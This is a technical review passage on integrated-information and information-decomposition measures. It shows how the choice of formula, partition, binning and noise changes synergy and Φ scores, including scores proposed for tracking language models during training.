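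Tegmark also compared stochastic interaction with decoder-based Φ on 3,000 sets of randomly generated probabilities, and the two nearly coincided. But they differ by 1 bit for the two units that copy a new coin flip at every step. Tegmark considers it debatable whether this case should count as integration. The units share a source but pass no information to each other. More data would not settle the question, because each formula correctly computes the quantity it defines.

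### Integration as a mixture

Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond integrated information*, used ΦID to explain why measures of integrated information disagree. Each measure adds up a different selection of ΦID's sixteen terms, which they sorted into six groups. Information can stay where it was, move from one unit to the other, spread from one unit to both, or disappear from one of two units that held it. It can also pass from the pair as a whole to single units, or from single units to the pair as a whole, which they call downward and upward causation.

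They illustrate this with three systems of two units. All the units start with independent random bits, and whole-minus-sum Φ is 1 bit in each case:

| System | Only non-zero ΦID term | Whole-minus-sum | Synergy (MMI) | Geometric | Causal density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B takes A's value; A becomes random | Transfer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A becomes the XOR of both; B becomes random | Downward causation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
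| Random values that preserve a match or a difference | Synergistic storage | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

*All values in bits.*

Whole-minus-sum Φ cannot distinguish a system with transfer from one with synergistic storage, though the difference might matter a great deal to an overseer. Transfer is ordinary communication between components, whereas in synergistic storage a pair of components holds information that neither reveals by itself. The decomposition also shows that Φ can go negative because the formula subtracts persistent redundancy twice.

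Mediano and colleagues conclude that the measures differ in principle as well as in practice, and are not approximations of one underlying quantity. This is the sceptics' strongest point. If the measures were noisy estimates of the same quantity, a developer could average them or collect more data. But averaging different kinds of quantity would only hide which one had changed.

Monitoring the sixteen terms separately, instead of a single number, requires further choices because mutual information alone does not determine the terms. The analyst must first choose a definition of redundancy for one target, and then another for information that both units carry now and both carry at the next step. These choices introduce a different kind of disagreement, which is easiest to see in the simpler case of PID.

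### How much synergy depends on convention

With two sources and one target, a PID has four parts, but the data supply only three equations, so one number must be set by convention. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) shows how the choice of that number affects the decomposition. Let I₁ and I₂ be the information that each source provides about the target, and I₁₂ the information they provide together. The co-information, C = I₁ + I₂ − I₁₂, equals redundancy minus synergy.

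If C is positive, redundancy must be at least C, because synergy cannot be negative. Any redundancy beyond that requires an equal amount of synergy to keep the difference the same. If C is negative, synergy must be at least −C, and any more of it requires an equal amount of redundancy. Van Santen and colleagues call this matching extra amount the overlap, δ:

R = max(C, 0) + δ

S = max(−C, 0) + δ

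Each bit of overlap also reduces the unique information of both sources by one bit. Since unique information cannot be negative either, δ can range from zero to min(I₁, I₂) − max(C, 0).

For the AND gate, where each source alone provides 0.311 bits, C is −0.189. Redundancy is therefore equal to δ, synergy is 0.189 + δ, and δ can be at most 0.311. Established methods use different points in this range:

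| Method | Overlap | Redundancy | Synergy | Unique, each source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi | 0 | 0 | 0.189 | 0.311 |
| I_dep | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.271 | 0.229 |
| BROJA | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0 |
| MMI | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0 |

*All values in bits.*

Hi-Fi's version for information always sets the overlap to zero, while MMI always sets it to the maximum. BROJA keeps the relation between each source and the target fixed and finds the greatest net redundancy compatible with it. I_dep also keeps some features of the data fixed, but its overlap is never larger than BROJA's.

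Neither extreme is always right. Suppose the sources are two independent coin flips and the target is the pair of results. Each source provides 1 bit about the target, both together provide 2, and C is zero. The sources have nothing in common, so the sensible answer is 1 bit of unique information from each. Now suppose each source contains a shared coin flip and a private one, and the target consists of the shared flip and whether the private flips differ. I₁, I₂, I₁₂ and C are the same as before, but there is now 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. MMI gives this second answer in both cases, and Hi-Fi gives no redundancy or synergy in either. No method that uses only I₁, I₂ and I₁₂ could get both right.

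Van Santen and colleagues tested how much this matters in less artificial cases. They simulated pairs of inputs and a binary target whose log-odds were a weighted sum of the inputs, with no interaction term. MMI gave noticeable synergy, more than 1% of the total information, in 86% of these cases. In 46% of the cases there was no net synergy, so all of MMI's synergy was overlap, and another valid convention would have set it to zero. Overlap made up 68% of MMI's synergy across the whole set, and still made up 44% when the model included an interaction between the inputs.

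Given these figures, synergy under MMI is not proof that two components interact. Some synergy in additive models is real, however. In the other 40% of cases, the net synergy was positive, so any PID without negative parts must include some synergy. The AND gate, a limiting case of an additive model on the log-odds scale, has at least 0.189 bits of synergy under every such PID.

The problem grows quickly with the number of sources. A PID has one free number with two sources, 11 with three, 151 with four and 7,548 with five. Decomposing the joint contribution of even five attention heads would require settling nearly all of the parts by convention.

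### Consequences for scores from language models

The study that identified a synergistic core used ΦID on pairs of heads, not PID with one target. Van Santen and colleagues' proofs assume that no part is negative, while ΦID under MMI can produce negative terms. The proofs therefore do not establish that the published scores must be the largest possible, or that 46% of them are pure convention. But a simple example shows that ΦID has a closely related problem.

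Take two unconnected units that each keep an independent random bit forever. Each provides 1 bit about the pair's next state, so MMI counts 1 bit as redundant, although the units have nothing in common. To find persistent synergy, one takes what the pair provides, subtracts what each unit provides, adds back the redundancy, and then repeats the same operation across the next states:

- about both next states together, 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1;
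- about A's next state alone, 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0;
- about B's next state alone, 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0;
- about what the next states share, 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

Persistent synergy is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 bits, which is all the information the pair carries about its future. Four other terms equal −1 and balance the total. Williams and Beer's original definition of redundancy gives the same result here.

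If the two units instead always hold the same bit, persistent synergy is zero and persistent redundancy is 1 bit. Breaking the relationship between the units therefore increases their synergy, while leaving each unit just as predictable from its own past. Van Santen and colleagues credit Varley with the general argument that breaking up a system can raise its MMI synergy, as long as each part stays correlated with its own previous value. This is nearly the opposite of how a measure of integration should behave.

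Attention heads could produce the same effect. Two heads whose outputs change slowly and independently would have high persistent synergy and low persistent redundancy, the combination that places heads high in the synergistic core. The middle layers might then score high because their heads are persistent and different from one another, even with no cooperation between them. Whether this happens in practice has to be tested, because real heads process the same text and so are not independent, and because the ranking depends on comparisons with all the other heads.

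A researcher could test whether the ranking measures cooperation between heads by pairing each head's series with another head's series from a different reply. This would preserve each head's persistence but remove any cooperation. If the ranking stayed much the same, it could not be measuring cooperation. The damage from removing high-ranking heads would still be real but would need a different explanation.

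### Where the measures agree

Defenders of the scores can reply that the hardest cases are artificial. The two formulas differ by 1 bit on a shared coin flip, but they gave nearly the same values on Tegmark's random examples. Even in the comparison that sceptics cite most, every pair of the six measures had a rank correlation of at least 0.77 across the six wiring patterns. BROJA, MMI and Williams and Beer's original definition of redundancy also give the same answer in the Gaussian case that Barrett studied.

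The agreement between definitions in the Gaussian result is limited reassurance, because methods can agree by sharing a convention. Van Santen and colleagues describe a linear system in which X₁ equals 0.8 X₂ plus noise, and the target equals 0.4 X₁ + 0.8 X₂ plus noise. The system has no interactions and its sources are redundant on balance, but the three definitions that coincide give 0.107 bits of synergy, or 17% of the total information. Hi-Fi classifies the same 0.107 bits as unique information from X₁.

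The sign of the co-information is more reliable, because analysts who use the same sources, target and data will get the same sign whichever PID they choose. If the co-information is negative, synergy must be at least as large as its absolute value under any PID without negative parts. In the study of vision-language models, co-information tracked accuracy about as well as synergy did.

Because of that guarantee, the popular robustness check of comparing results across PID measures is uninformative when the result is whether redundancy or synergy dominates. Van Santen and colleagues discuss a study of symptom networks that presented consistent patterns across five PID measures as a sign of robustness, but the measures had to agree on any pattern of that kind. A useful check would compare results that depend on how each measure defines the overlap, such as which pairs have the most synergy.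 The synergistic-core study ranks heads by synergy and redundancy separately, so its ranking could change with the measure even though the sign of the co-information is fixed.

An analyst can sometimes use the data to help choose the overlap. Van Santen and colleagues compare the real distribution with the most random one that has the same relationships between every two variables. Any difference must come from a pattern that involves all three variables. The difference is 1 bit for the target that combines a shared flip with two private ones, and zero for the two independent flips, so it separates the cases that I₁, I₂ and I₁₂ could not. A standard statistical test can show whether the difference is larger than expected by chance. But the difference is always zero for Gaussian variables, so it doesn't help an analyst who treats activations as Gaussian.

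A different defence is that an overseer does not need the measures to agree. If one formula reliably changed before a model became dangerous, a developer could use it without settling what integration really is. This is a fair answer to the claim that the scores are useless, but it leaves much less evidence for each formula, because support for one no longer counts as support for the others. The O-information peak before grokking, the emergence scores that helped to predict reward and the damage caused by removing synergistic heads would be findings about separate quantities, and a developer would have to validate whichever one they planned to use.

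## How the choice of parts and partition changes the score

Most of these measures compare a whole with its parts, so their scores depend on the formula, the list of units, and the partition, which groups the units into parts. Causal density and O-information need a list of units but no partition. Mediano and colleagues note that new measures of integrated information have often come with their own ways of choosing the partition, so two published scores can differ for that reason alone.

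### A worked example with four units

In a simple example, a network has four units, A, B, C and D, that each hold 0 or 1. A and B swap values at every step, and so do C and D. The starting values are four independent coin flips. The current state determines the next one, so the whole network carries 4 bits from one step to the next.

Whole-minus-sum Φ subtracts what each part predicts about its own next state from what the whole system predicts about its next state. If the analyst cuts between the pairs, each pair predicts all 2 bits of its own next state, so Φ is 4 − 2 − 2 = 0 bits. Under the atomic partition, every unit is a separate part. A's next value is B's current value, which A's current value does not help predict, and the same holds for the other three units. The parts therefore predict 0 bits of their own next states, and Φ is 4 bits.

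| Partition | Bits the parts carry | Φ (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| AB and CD | 2 + 2 | 0 |
| One unit and the other three (four such cuts) | 0 + 2 | 2 |
| AC and BD, or AD and BC | 0 + 0 | 4 |
| Atomic | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 4 |

Scores of 0 and 4 are both correct, but they measure different things. The minimum information partition gives 0 because the system consists of two independent halves, and the atomic partition gives 4 because no unit predicts its own future.

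The score also depends on what the analyst counts as a unit. If the analyst had treated each pair as a single unit, the atomic partition would have given 0 too.

### What counts as a part in a transformer

A transformer's design leaves open which components to treat as the parts. In Llama 3.1 8B, an analyst could reasonably use the 32 layers, the 1,024 attention heads or the roughly 459,000 feed-forward units. The choice can change the result, as it did when Zhang and colleagues switched from heads to feed-forward blocks. If the parts are experts, as they were for one model in Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues' study, the analyst must also decide what value to record for an expert at tokens it did not process.

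Researchers can also change the score by replacing the units with new coordinates, such as principal components. In one two-unit example, each unit's next activation is 0.9 times the other's current activation plus independent Gaussian noise, and both activations keep a variance of 1. The pair carries 2.4 bits from one step to the next, but neither unit predicts its own next activation, so whole-minus-sum Φ is 2.4 bits. If the same data are described by the sum and difference of the two activations, the next sum is 0.9 times the current sum plus noise, and the next difference is −0.9 times the current difference plus noise. Each coordinate now carries 1.2 bits about its own next value, so Φ is zero.

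Describing the two units by the sum and difference of their activations loses no information, since both activations can be recovered from them. If the units were slightly correlated, principal component analysis would pick these two coordinates. The choice of coordinates is a particular concern for the residual stream. Other components take weighted sums of its numbers as input, so there is little reason to treat the individual numbers as its natural parts.

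### The cost of searching for the weakest cut

Once the units are fixed, the standard approach is to try every cut and keep the one that loses the least information. For N units there are

2^(N−1) − 1

ways to cut the system in two. That makes 7 cuts for four units, 127 for 8, about 537 million for 30, and about 5 × 10^300 for 1,000. Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2017), in *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, estimated that trying every two-way cut of 100 units would take their computer 1.16 × 10^25 seconds, which is more than 10^17 years.

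Allowing any number of parts makes the search longer still. The number of ways to divide a set into groups, called the Bell number, is 4,140 for 8 units and more than 4.2 million for 12 (Toker and Sommer, 2019, *Information integration in large brain networks*).

The number of possible cuts also depends on what a cut is allowed to separate. Krohn and Ostwald (2016), in *Computing Integrated Information*, let a cut separate a unit's past state from its present state, which gives 32,767 two-way cuts for 8 units instead of 127. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* explains that partitions in IIT 4.0 have a direction and can remove a part's inputs, its outputs or both. Each two-way split therefore gives three cuts, for a total of 381 for 8 units.

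### Why normalisation can change the answer

A plain search for the smallest loss tends to separate one unit from all the rest, because a single unit has little information to lose. Toker and Sommer consider such cuts of little use for understanding a brain. They follow Tononi's early work and divide each cut's loss by the entropy of whichever part has less:

normalised loss = Φ(cut) / min{ H(part 1), H(part 2) }

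The search chooses the cut with the smallest normalised loss, but the reported Φ is that cut's loss before normalisation. Suppose that separating one unit with 1 bit of entropy from the rest loses 0.6 bits, while cutting the system into halves with 4 bits each loses 1 bit. Without normalisation, the search chooses the first cut and Φ is 0.6 bits. Normalisation divides the losses by 1 and 4, giving 0.6 and 0.25, so the search chooses the halves and Φ is 1 bit.

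The rule can also make the score jump. Suppose training strengthens the connections between the halves, so that cutting between them loses more information. The reported Φ rises with this loss until it reaches 2.4 bits, where the two cuts have equal normalised losses. Just beyond that point, the search switches to cutting off the single unit, and a developer would see Φ drop to 0.6 bits even though no connection had weakened.

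Kitazono and colleagues note that this normalisation is also inappropriate for continuous variables, because their entropy can be negative. Dividing by a negative entropy would make the largest loss look like the smallest. Multiplying all the activations by a constant also changes their entropy but not their mutual information, so the chosen cut can depend on the units of measurement.

Arsiwalla and Verschure object that normalisation is meant only to select the cut but also affects the value and meaning of Φ. They instead use the partition that loses the most information, which let them compute a version of Φ for a map of 998 regions of the human brain, assuming linear dynamics. But this partition gives 4 bits for the four-unit system, so it cannot be used to tell that a system consists of separate halves. IIT 3.0 dropped normalisation, and IIT 4.0 uses a different kind. Kitazono and colleagues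 call it an open question whether to normalise at all.

### Faster searches and their accuracy

Some measures are submodular, which is similar to having diminishing returns. Adding a unit to a small group raises the measure at least as much as adding it to a larger group that contains the small one. For these measures, Queyranne's algorithm finds the best two-way cut without trying them all. *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss* (Hidaka and Oizumi, 2017) proved that the mutual information between two parts at a single moment is submodular. Its search took 1 second for 40 units, compared with an estimated 123 days for trying every cut, and 2.7 hours for 1,000 units. However, mutual information at a single moment ignores how the system changes. In the four-unit example, the values at any one moment are independent, so every cut scores zero and the search can't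 single out the cut between the pairs.

Kitazono and colleagues tried the same algorithm on stochastic interaction and geometric Φ, which do take time into account but are not submodular. In simulated networks of 14 units, small enough to check every cut, it always found the right cut for stochastic interaction. For geometric Φ, it succeeded in every network with random connections and in 97% of those made of two separate blocks. When it failed, the score was nearly right but the cut was completely wrong, because it separated one unit from the rest instead of separating the two blocks. The algorithm also found the right cut in recordings from a monkey's brain, for all 100 sets of 14 electrodes they selected.

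Queyranne's algorithm does much worse when the measure is normalised. Toker and Sommer used it to minimise normalised geometric Φ in 100 simulated networks of 14 or 16 units, and it found the best cut in only 3. Spectral clustering, which groups units according to the correlations between them, found the best cut in 95. It was less accurate on real recordings from two monkeys, where it matched the best cut exactly in 113 of 224 sets of electrodes, compared with 40 for Queyranne's algorithm.

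To test spectral clustering on larger networks, Toker and Sommer built networks from two disconnected halves, so that they knew the correct cut. The scores were very close to the correct value at every size. The chosen cut closely resembled the correct one in 37 of 40 networks with 50 units, but in only 10 of 40 with 300 units. The score can therefore be more trustworthy than the cut. A reliable score may be enough for an overseer who wants a single number, but not for one who wants to know which heads work together.

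Clustering may be less suitable for language models, because it could group heads that share an input but exchange no information. Kitazono and colleagues recommend checking any fast search against an exhaustive one on small random subsets of the units. This check takes little compute with activations, although a search that works on 14 heads could still fail on 1,000.

### Skipping the search

The atomic partition needs no search. Toker and Sommer introduced another option, the maximum modularity partition, in their 2016 comparison of measures. It divides a network into modules, which are groups of units more densely connected to each other than to other units. An algorithm can find these modules quickly. With either partition, the two kinds of Φ that Toker and Sommer tested took less than five seconds to compute, even on their largest networks.

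How well these partitions substitute for the best two-way cut depends on the formula. Across 15 networks of 12 units, decoder-based Φ computed with the atomic partition had a correlation of 0.91 with its value for the best two-way cut. For regression-based whole-minus-sum Φ, the correlation was 0.10. With the modularity partition, the correlations for the two formulas were 0.58 and 0.59.

Shortcuts for choosing a partition can be judged by how well the resulting score detects a known separation, as well as by how closely they match the best cut. When Toker and Sommer split networks into disconnected halves, the regression-based score detected the separation more reliably with either shortcut than with the best two-way cut, even though the task seemed to favour two-way cuts. Decoder-based Φ did worst with the modularity partition.

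In a large model, the atomic partition doesn't distinguish local from global integration. A model whose heads exchange information only within small groups would get a high score, just as the two separate pairs do. The modularity partition would detect the groups, but it depends on the threshold the analyst sets for a connection.

### How well the shortcuts track exact Φ

These tests compare shortcuts with a full search for the same formula. Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019), in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, compared shortcuts with Φ itself, as IIT 3.0 defines it. They generated 2,032 random networks of three to six on-off units, small enough that they could calculate Φ exactly.

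One approximation, which considers only cuts that separate a single unit from the rest, had a correlation above 0.99 with exact Φ. This high correlation fits the tendency of searches without normalisation to isolate single units, but it may not hold for large systems with weakly connected modules. For whole-minus-sum Φ, the same approximation gives 2 bits in the four-unit example instead of the correct 0. It also saves little time overall, because it still requires the probability of every transition and the rest of the calculation grows exponentially. For exact Φ, each additional unit multiplies the amount of computation by more than 50.

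Measures that need only a recording are much cheaper and less accurate. They also give one value for a whole network, whereas Φ varies with the network's state, so Nilsen and colleagues compared them with the highest Φ each network reached:

| Measure | Rank correlation with highest Φ |
|---|---|
| Number of states the network can reach | 0.83 |
| Decoder-based Φ | 0.82 |
| Compressibility of the recording | 0.72 |
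| Stochastic interaction | 0.54 |
| Mutual information between parts | 0.31 |

A simple count of reachable states gave the best result, but it requires full knowledge of the network and does not measure integration. Part of the agreement came from easy cases. Many networks had a highest Φ of exactly 0 or 1, the latter typically because the units formed a one-way loop. Without these networks, the correlations for the top two measures fell to about 0.70. Low scores indicated low Φ fairly well, but networks with high scores had a wide range of Φ values. An overseer usually has to judge one particular model, and Nilsen and colleagues conclude that the measures are unreliable for individual networks, although they may help to compare groups of them.

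Their recordings were also unusually informative because they repeatedly reset each network until it had started from every possible state, which nobody can do with a language model.

### Pairwise averages and summaries

The studies of synergistic cores analyse two heads at a time, which avoids partitioning the model. Riedl and Rosas explain that decomposing all the units together is intractable. A model with 300 heads has about 4.5 million groups of three heads and 331 million groups of four.

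Scores computed on pairs of units can miss all of the information that a larger group carries about its next state. For example, three units could take new random values at every step, except that the number of units holding 1 always stays odd or always stays even. Together, the three units carry 1 bit about their next state. Any two of them carry no information about their own next state, because the third can take whichever value keeps the total odd or even. Every pairwise score is therefore zero, and so is their average.

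*A scalable estimator of higher-order information in complex dynamical systems* (Liardi, Blackburne and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to include larger groups. Its measure starts with the information that the system's past carries about its future. It then subtracts the least that any system could carry if it had the same relationship between each past unit and each future unit. The remainder cannot come from those one-to-one relationships. In recordings from mice choosing between two images, this remainder was higher when the mice chose correctly. The effects were stronger when the calculation included more recording sites, so pairs alone would have understated the difference. But the fast version of the method assumes Gaussian data and works from covariances, so it would still miss the odd-or-even rule.

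Reducing many units to a few averages, as Pigozzi and Levin did, creates a different problem, because Φ then depends on which units are averaged together. If A is averaged with B and C with D in the four-unit example, neither average ever changes. Each carries 1.5 bits about its own future, and Φ is 3 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. If A is averaged with C and B with D instead, the two averages swap at every step and Φ is 3 bits. Principal components, which Li used, have the further drawback of favouring large variations, so the first few components leave out small ones through which units could cooperate. None of the accuracy tests above covers this kind of reduction.

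### When a fixed convention is enough

A developer who only wants to follow one model through training can reasonably use any partition, as long as it stays the same. The score then has a consistent definition, and a sudden change in it is worth investigating even if nobody can say what the absolute value means. Fixing the partition also avoids the jumps that occur when a normalised search picks a different cut for each saved copy of the model.

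A fixed partition can miss the change the developer cares about. Suppose training joins the two separate pairs into a ring, where A copies B, B copies C, C copies D and D copies A. The system can no longer be cut without losing information, and Φ across the minimum information partition rises from 0 to 2 bits. The score across the atomic partition stays at 4 bits.

Fixing the cut between the original pairs would detect the ring, but could also cause a false alarm. If training changed the partners, so that A swapped with C and B with D, the score across that cut would jump from 0 to 4 bits even though the system would still be two separate pairs. This could happen in a real network if heads changed roles during training. Computing the atomic score and the scores across both the original cut and a newly chosen one would help to tell these cases apart.

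The defence does not extend to comparisons between models of different sizes. If two unconnected copies of the four-unit system are treated as one system, the minimum information partition still gives 0, while the atomic score doubles from 4 to 8 bits. The average whole-minus-sum Φ over all pairs of units falls from 0.67 to 0.29 bits, because most of the new pairs share no information. An alarm threshold set on a small model could therefore be too low or too high for a larger one, depending on the shortcut, even if the larger model did nothing new.

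## How binning, noise and time step change the score

Two analysts who use the same formula, units and partition can still get different scores from the same recording. Every integration measure is computed from probabilities, but a recording contains only activations. To turn activations into probabilities, an analyst has to choose how finely to bin them, how much noise to assume and how far apart in time to compare them.

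### Why the exact answer is infinite or constant

A trained network is usually deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. Suppose the input can be any number between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and a unit passes it on unchanged. The first decimal digit of the activation provides about 3.3 bits about the input, and every further digit provides another 3.3. There is no last digit, so the mutual information between the input and the activation is infinite.

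With a finite dataset, the mutual information between inputs and activations is finite, but it stays the same throughout training. If 4,096 equally likely inputs all produce different activations, each input can be identified from its activations. The mutual information is then log₂ 4,096, or 12 bits, whether the network is untrained, half trained or fully trained. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) explains that this happens for almost any weights when the units use a strictly increasing function such as tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. ReLU units can lose information about negative inputs, but *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) reports that similar problems affect them too.

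If a graph shows this quantity rising and falling as such a network trains, the changes must come from how the researchers estimated it. Most of them used binning, which replaces each activation with the interval it falls into. Take four equally likely activations, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, on a range from 0 to 1. Two equal bins group the first two activations together and the last two together, which gives 1 bit. Four bins separate 0.6 from 0.9 and give 1.5 bits. Ten bins separate all four and give 2 bits.

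Now suppose training halves every activation while the bins stay where they are:

| Number of bins | Original activations | Halved activations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |

*All values in bits.*

The network has lost no information, because doubling the new activations recovers the old ones. But a developer using two bins would measure no information. An O-information score could change during grokking for the same reason if the bins stayed fixed while weight decay shrank the activations.

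Changes of scale are common in real networks. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) found in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* that the largest activation could differ by a factor of 100 between layers and between stages of training. With one set of bins for the whole network, nearly all the activations of some layers landed in the lowest bin. They instead set the bin boundaries separately for each layer and epoch, so that every bin held the same number of distinct values. This removes the effect of scale, but in the example above, two such bins give 1 bit for any four distinct activations, however close together some of them are.

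### How bins change synergy

Binning also changes how information divides into redundancy and synergy. For example, suppose the target is the sum of two independent random bits. The two bits together provide 1.5 bits of information about the sum and each alone provides 0.5, so redundancy under MMI is 0.5 bits and synergy is 1.0 bit. If an analyst records only whether the sum exceeds 1.5, the target becomes the AND of the two bits and synergy falls to 0.5 bits, even though the system hasn't changed.

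In that case synergy is larger than redundancy both before and after binning. This changes if the two bits are correlated, for example if they match 70% of the time:

| Source bits | Target | Redundancy (MMI) | Synergy (MMI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Sum | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Independent | Sum above 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Match 70% of the time | Sum | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Match 70% of the time | Sum above 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

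*All values in bits.*

In the last two rows, changing one threshold switches the system from synergy-dominated to redundancy-dominated. The co-information changes sign, so every PID measure would show the reversal. Analysts who use different measures are therefore certain to agree on the sign only if they use the same bins.

### The information bottleneck dispute

The effect of binning was at the centre of a long dispute about mutual information in neural networks. In 1999 Naftali Tishby and two colleagues introduced the information bottleneck, a principle for summarising data. A good summary T of an input X keeps what X reveals about a label Y and discards everything else. In mathematical terms, it minimises

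I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

where β sets how much the information about the label matters.

In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that deep networks learn to discard information about their input without being explicitly trained to. They trained a small tanh network to sort 4,096 binary patterns into two classes, and estimated the information in each layer by dividing each unit's activations into 30 bins. Early in training, the layers gained information about both the input and the label. They then lost information about the input during a long compression phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this compression explains why deep networks generalise well.

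Andrew Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with ReLU units and 100 bins. Their network classified about as well but showed no compression. They concluded that compression comes from tanh units, whose outputs bunch up near −1 and 1 as the weights grow. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, recount the argument that followed on a public review site. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network that did compress. Saxe and colleagues then tried two other estimators and still found no compression, while another group found it using its own estimator.

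Goldfeld and colleagues pointed out that both sides had plotted a quantity that cannot change. When they recalculated the original curves with smaller and smaller bins, the curves flattened towards 12 bits. They added a little random noise to every hidden unit, in training and in use, to obtain a quantity that does depend on the weights. On a test of handwritten digits, the network made 50 or 51 errors with a small amount of noise and 50 without it.

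In the noisy networks, the information about the input sometimes fell during training because the activations for inputs from the same class moved closer together until the noise blurred them into one another. Goldfeld and colleagues showed this with a single unit trained to separate the input 3 from the inputs −3, −1 and 1. As the unit's weight grew from zero, its four outputs first spread apart, which raised the information. Then the three outputs of the same class came back together near −1, and the information fell in two steps.

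Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that binned information in a deterministic network measures this clustering. Clustered points occupy fewer bins than spread-out points. Clustering is a real property of a network and may be worth tracking, but it isn't a loss of information. It also did not explain generalisation. When the team restricted the weights so that the units could not saturate, compression vanished and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% for the network that compressed.

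### Exact results and the current position

Lorenzen and colleagues tried to settle the dispute by removing the need to estimate the information. They trained quantised networks, in which each activation can take only 256 values. Because the network itself uses these coarse values, the information is finite and can be calculated exactly. The results partly supported each side. The output layer compressed in every experiment, and so did the last hidden layer of the tanh network. On the original task, the ReLU network showed no compression in its hidden layers.

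They also recalculated ordinary networks with 30, 100 and 256 bins and got different results each time. With 30 bins, the ReLU estimates became impossible because some later layers appeared to contain more information about the label than the layers that fed them. The exact method is limited in larger networks, where even the coarse activations identified nearly every input, so the information stayed at its maximum.

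*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) is the most careful recent test. Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks whose measured units output only 0 or 1, and concentrated on layers small enough for reliable estimates. In a large majority of experiments, the information ended at least 25% below its peak, but this compression was not a reliable sign of success. Across 19 groups of layers, more compressed layers went with significantly lower test accuracy in 12 groups and significantly higher accuracy in 4. A layer can compress by discarding irrelevant information or by failing to learn relevant information, and the total amount of information doesn't distinguish the two.

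Nothnagel and Geiger also question whether the earlier quantised results were exact, because eight units with 256 values each have about 10¹⁹ possible patterns, far more than any dataset can sample. This objection is strong for the digit images but weaker for the original task, where the 4,096 patterns are all the inputs that exist.

There is currently no good evidence that compression is universal. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) attributes the conflicting findings to estimators that depend heavily on their settings and are biased in small samples. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) also describes compression as dependent on the activation function and the estimator.

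Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, try to rescue the information bottleneck theory by replacing the information about the input with a quantity based on synergy. This quantity compares the information all the input features provide together with what each feature and the remaining features provide separately. With this definition they found compression for five activation functions, whereas the standard version showed it only for tanh. But they still used bins, because better estimators were too slow to run throughout training. They defend binning as a way to follow trends instead of exact values, but the earlier dispute was also about a trend, and that trend changed with the number of bins.

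### How noise changes the balance

An analyst can avoid bins by assuming that the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, which makes it possible to calculate information from correlations. The result then depends on noise, meaning whatever part of the target the sources do not predict. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, demonstrate the problem with two correlated sources, each with a variance of 20 and a covariance of 10. The target is half of one source plus half of the other plus noise. The sources and their weights never change, and only the variance of the noise increases:

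| Noise variance | Total information | Redundancy (MMI) | Synergy (MMI) | Synergy as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 35% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 26% |

*Information in bits.*

As expected, more noise reduces both synergy and redundancy, but it reduces synergy faster, so the system switches from synergy-dominated to redundancy-dominated at a noise variance of about 1.9. Dividing by the total information, the usual way to compare systems of different strength, does not remove this effect, as the last column shows. Division would work only if both parts grew in proportion to the total.

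As the noise approaches zero, the total information from both sources grows without limit while the information from each source alone approaches 1 bit, so synergy also grows without limit. An estimator that counts exact values would instead give zero synergy under MMI for the same noiseless system. In a recording of 1,000 samples, practically no value would repeat, so either source alone would identify the sample and therefore the target. Each source would appear to carry log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, the same as both together.

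Noise could also distort comparisons within a single language model, because some pairs of attention heads are more predictable than others. If noise affects ΦID as it does PID, the more predictable pairs could rank higher on synergy than on redundancy simply because they contain less noise.

### Comparing a system with random ones

Liardi and colleagues propose comparing each system with random systems that carry the same total information. For Gaussian data, the method has four steps:

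1. Calculate the total information and the PID of the real system.
2. Generate a random system by drawing its weights and correlations at random, then adjust its noise until its total information equals that of the real one.
3. Calculate the PID of the random system, and repeat the process many times.
4. Report where the real system's synergy falls among the random values. A score of 0.9 means that it has more synergy than 90% of random systems with the same total.

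A system needs to be compared with random systems that have the same total information because the typical balance of redundant, unique and synergistic information depends on that total. In random Gaussian systems with 1.4 bits in total, most of the information is usually unique to one source, while synergy dominates in those with 4.3 bits. In tests on artificial systems designed to be redundant, unique or synergistic, the score for the intended type stayed close to 1 as the noise increased a hundredfold. Liardi and colleagues also describe a version for discrete data, which compares a system with random logic gates whose outputs sometimes flip.

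The method was then applied to magnetic brain recordings from people who had taken LSD, ketamine or psilocybin. All the raw quantities were lower than with a placebo, because the total information had fallen. Dividing them by the total gave mostly insignificant and inconsistent results. Comparing them with random systems instead showed higher synergy and lower redundancy than with a placebo for all three drugs.

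The method also raised the correlation between two PID measures' estimates of how much each drug changed a person's synergy. Dividing by the total gave correlations from −0.44 to 0.22, while using the random systems gave correlations from 0.69 to 0.79. The improvement was statistically significant only for psilocybin.

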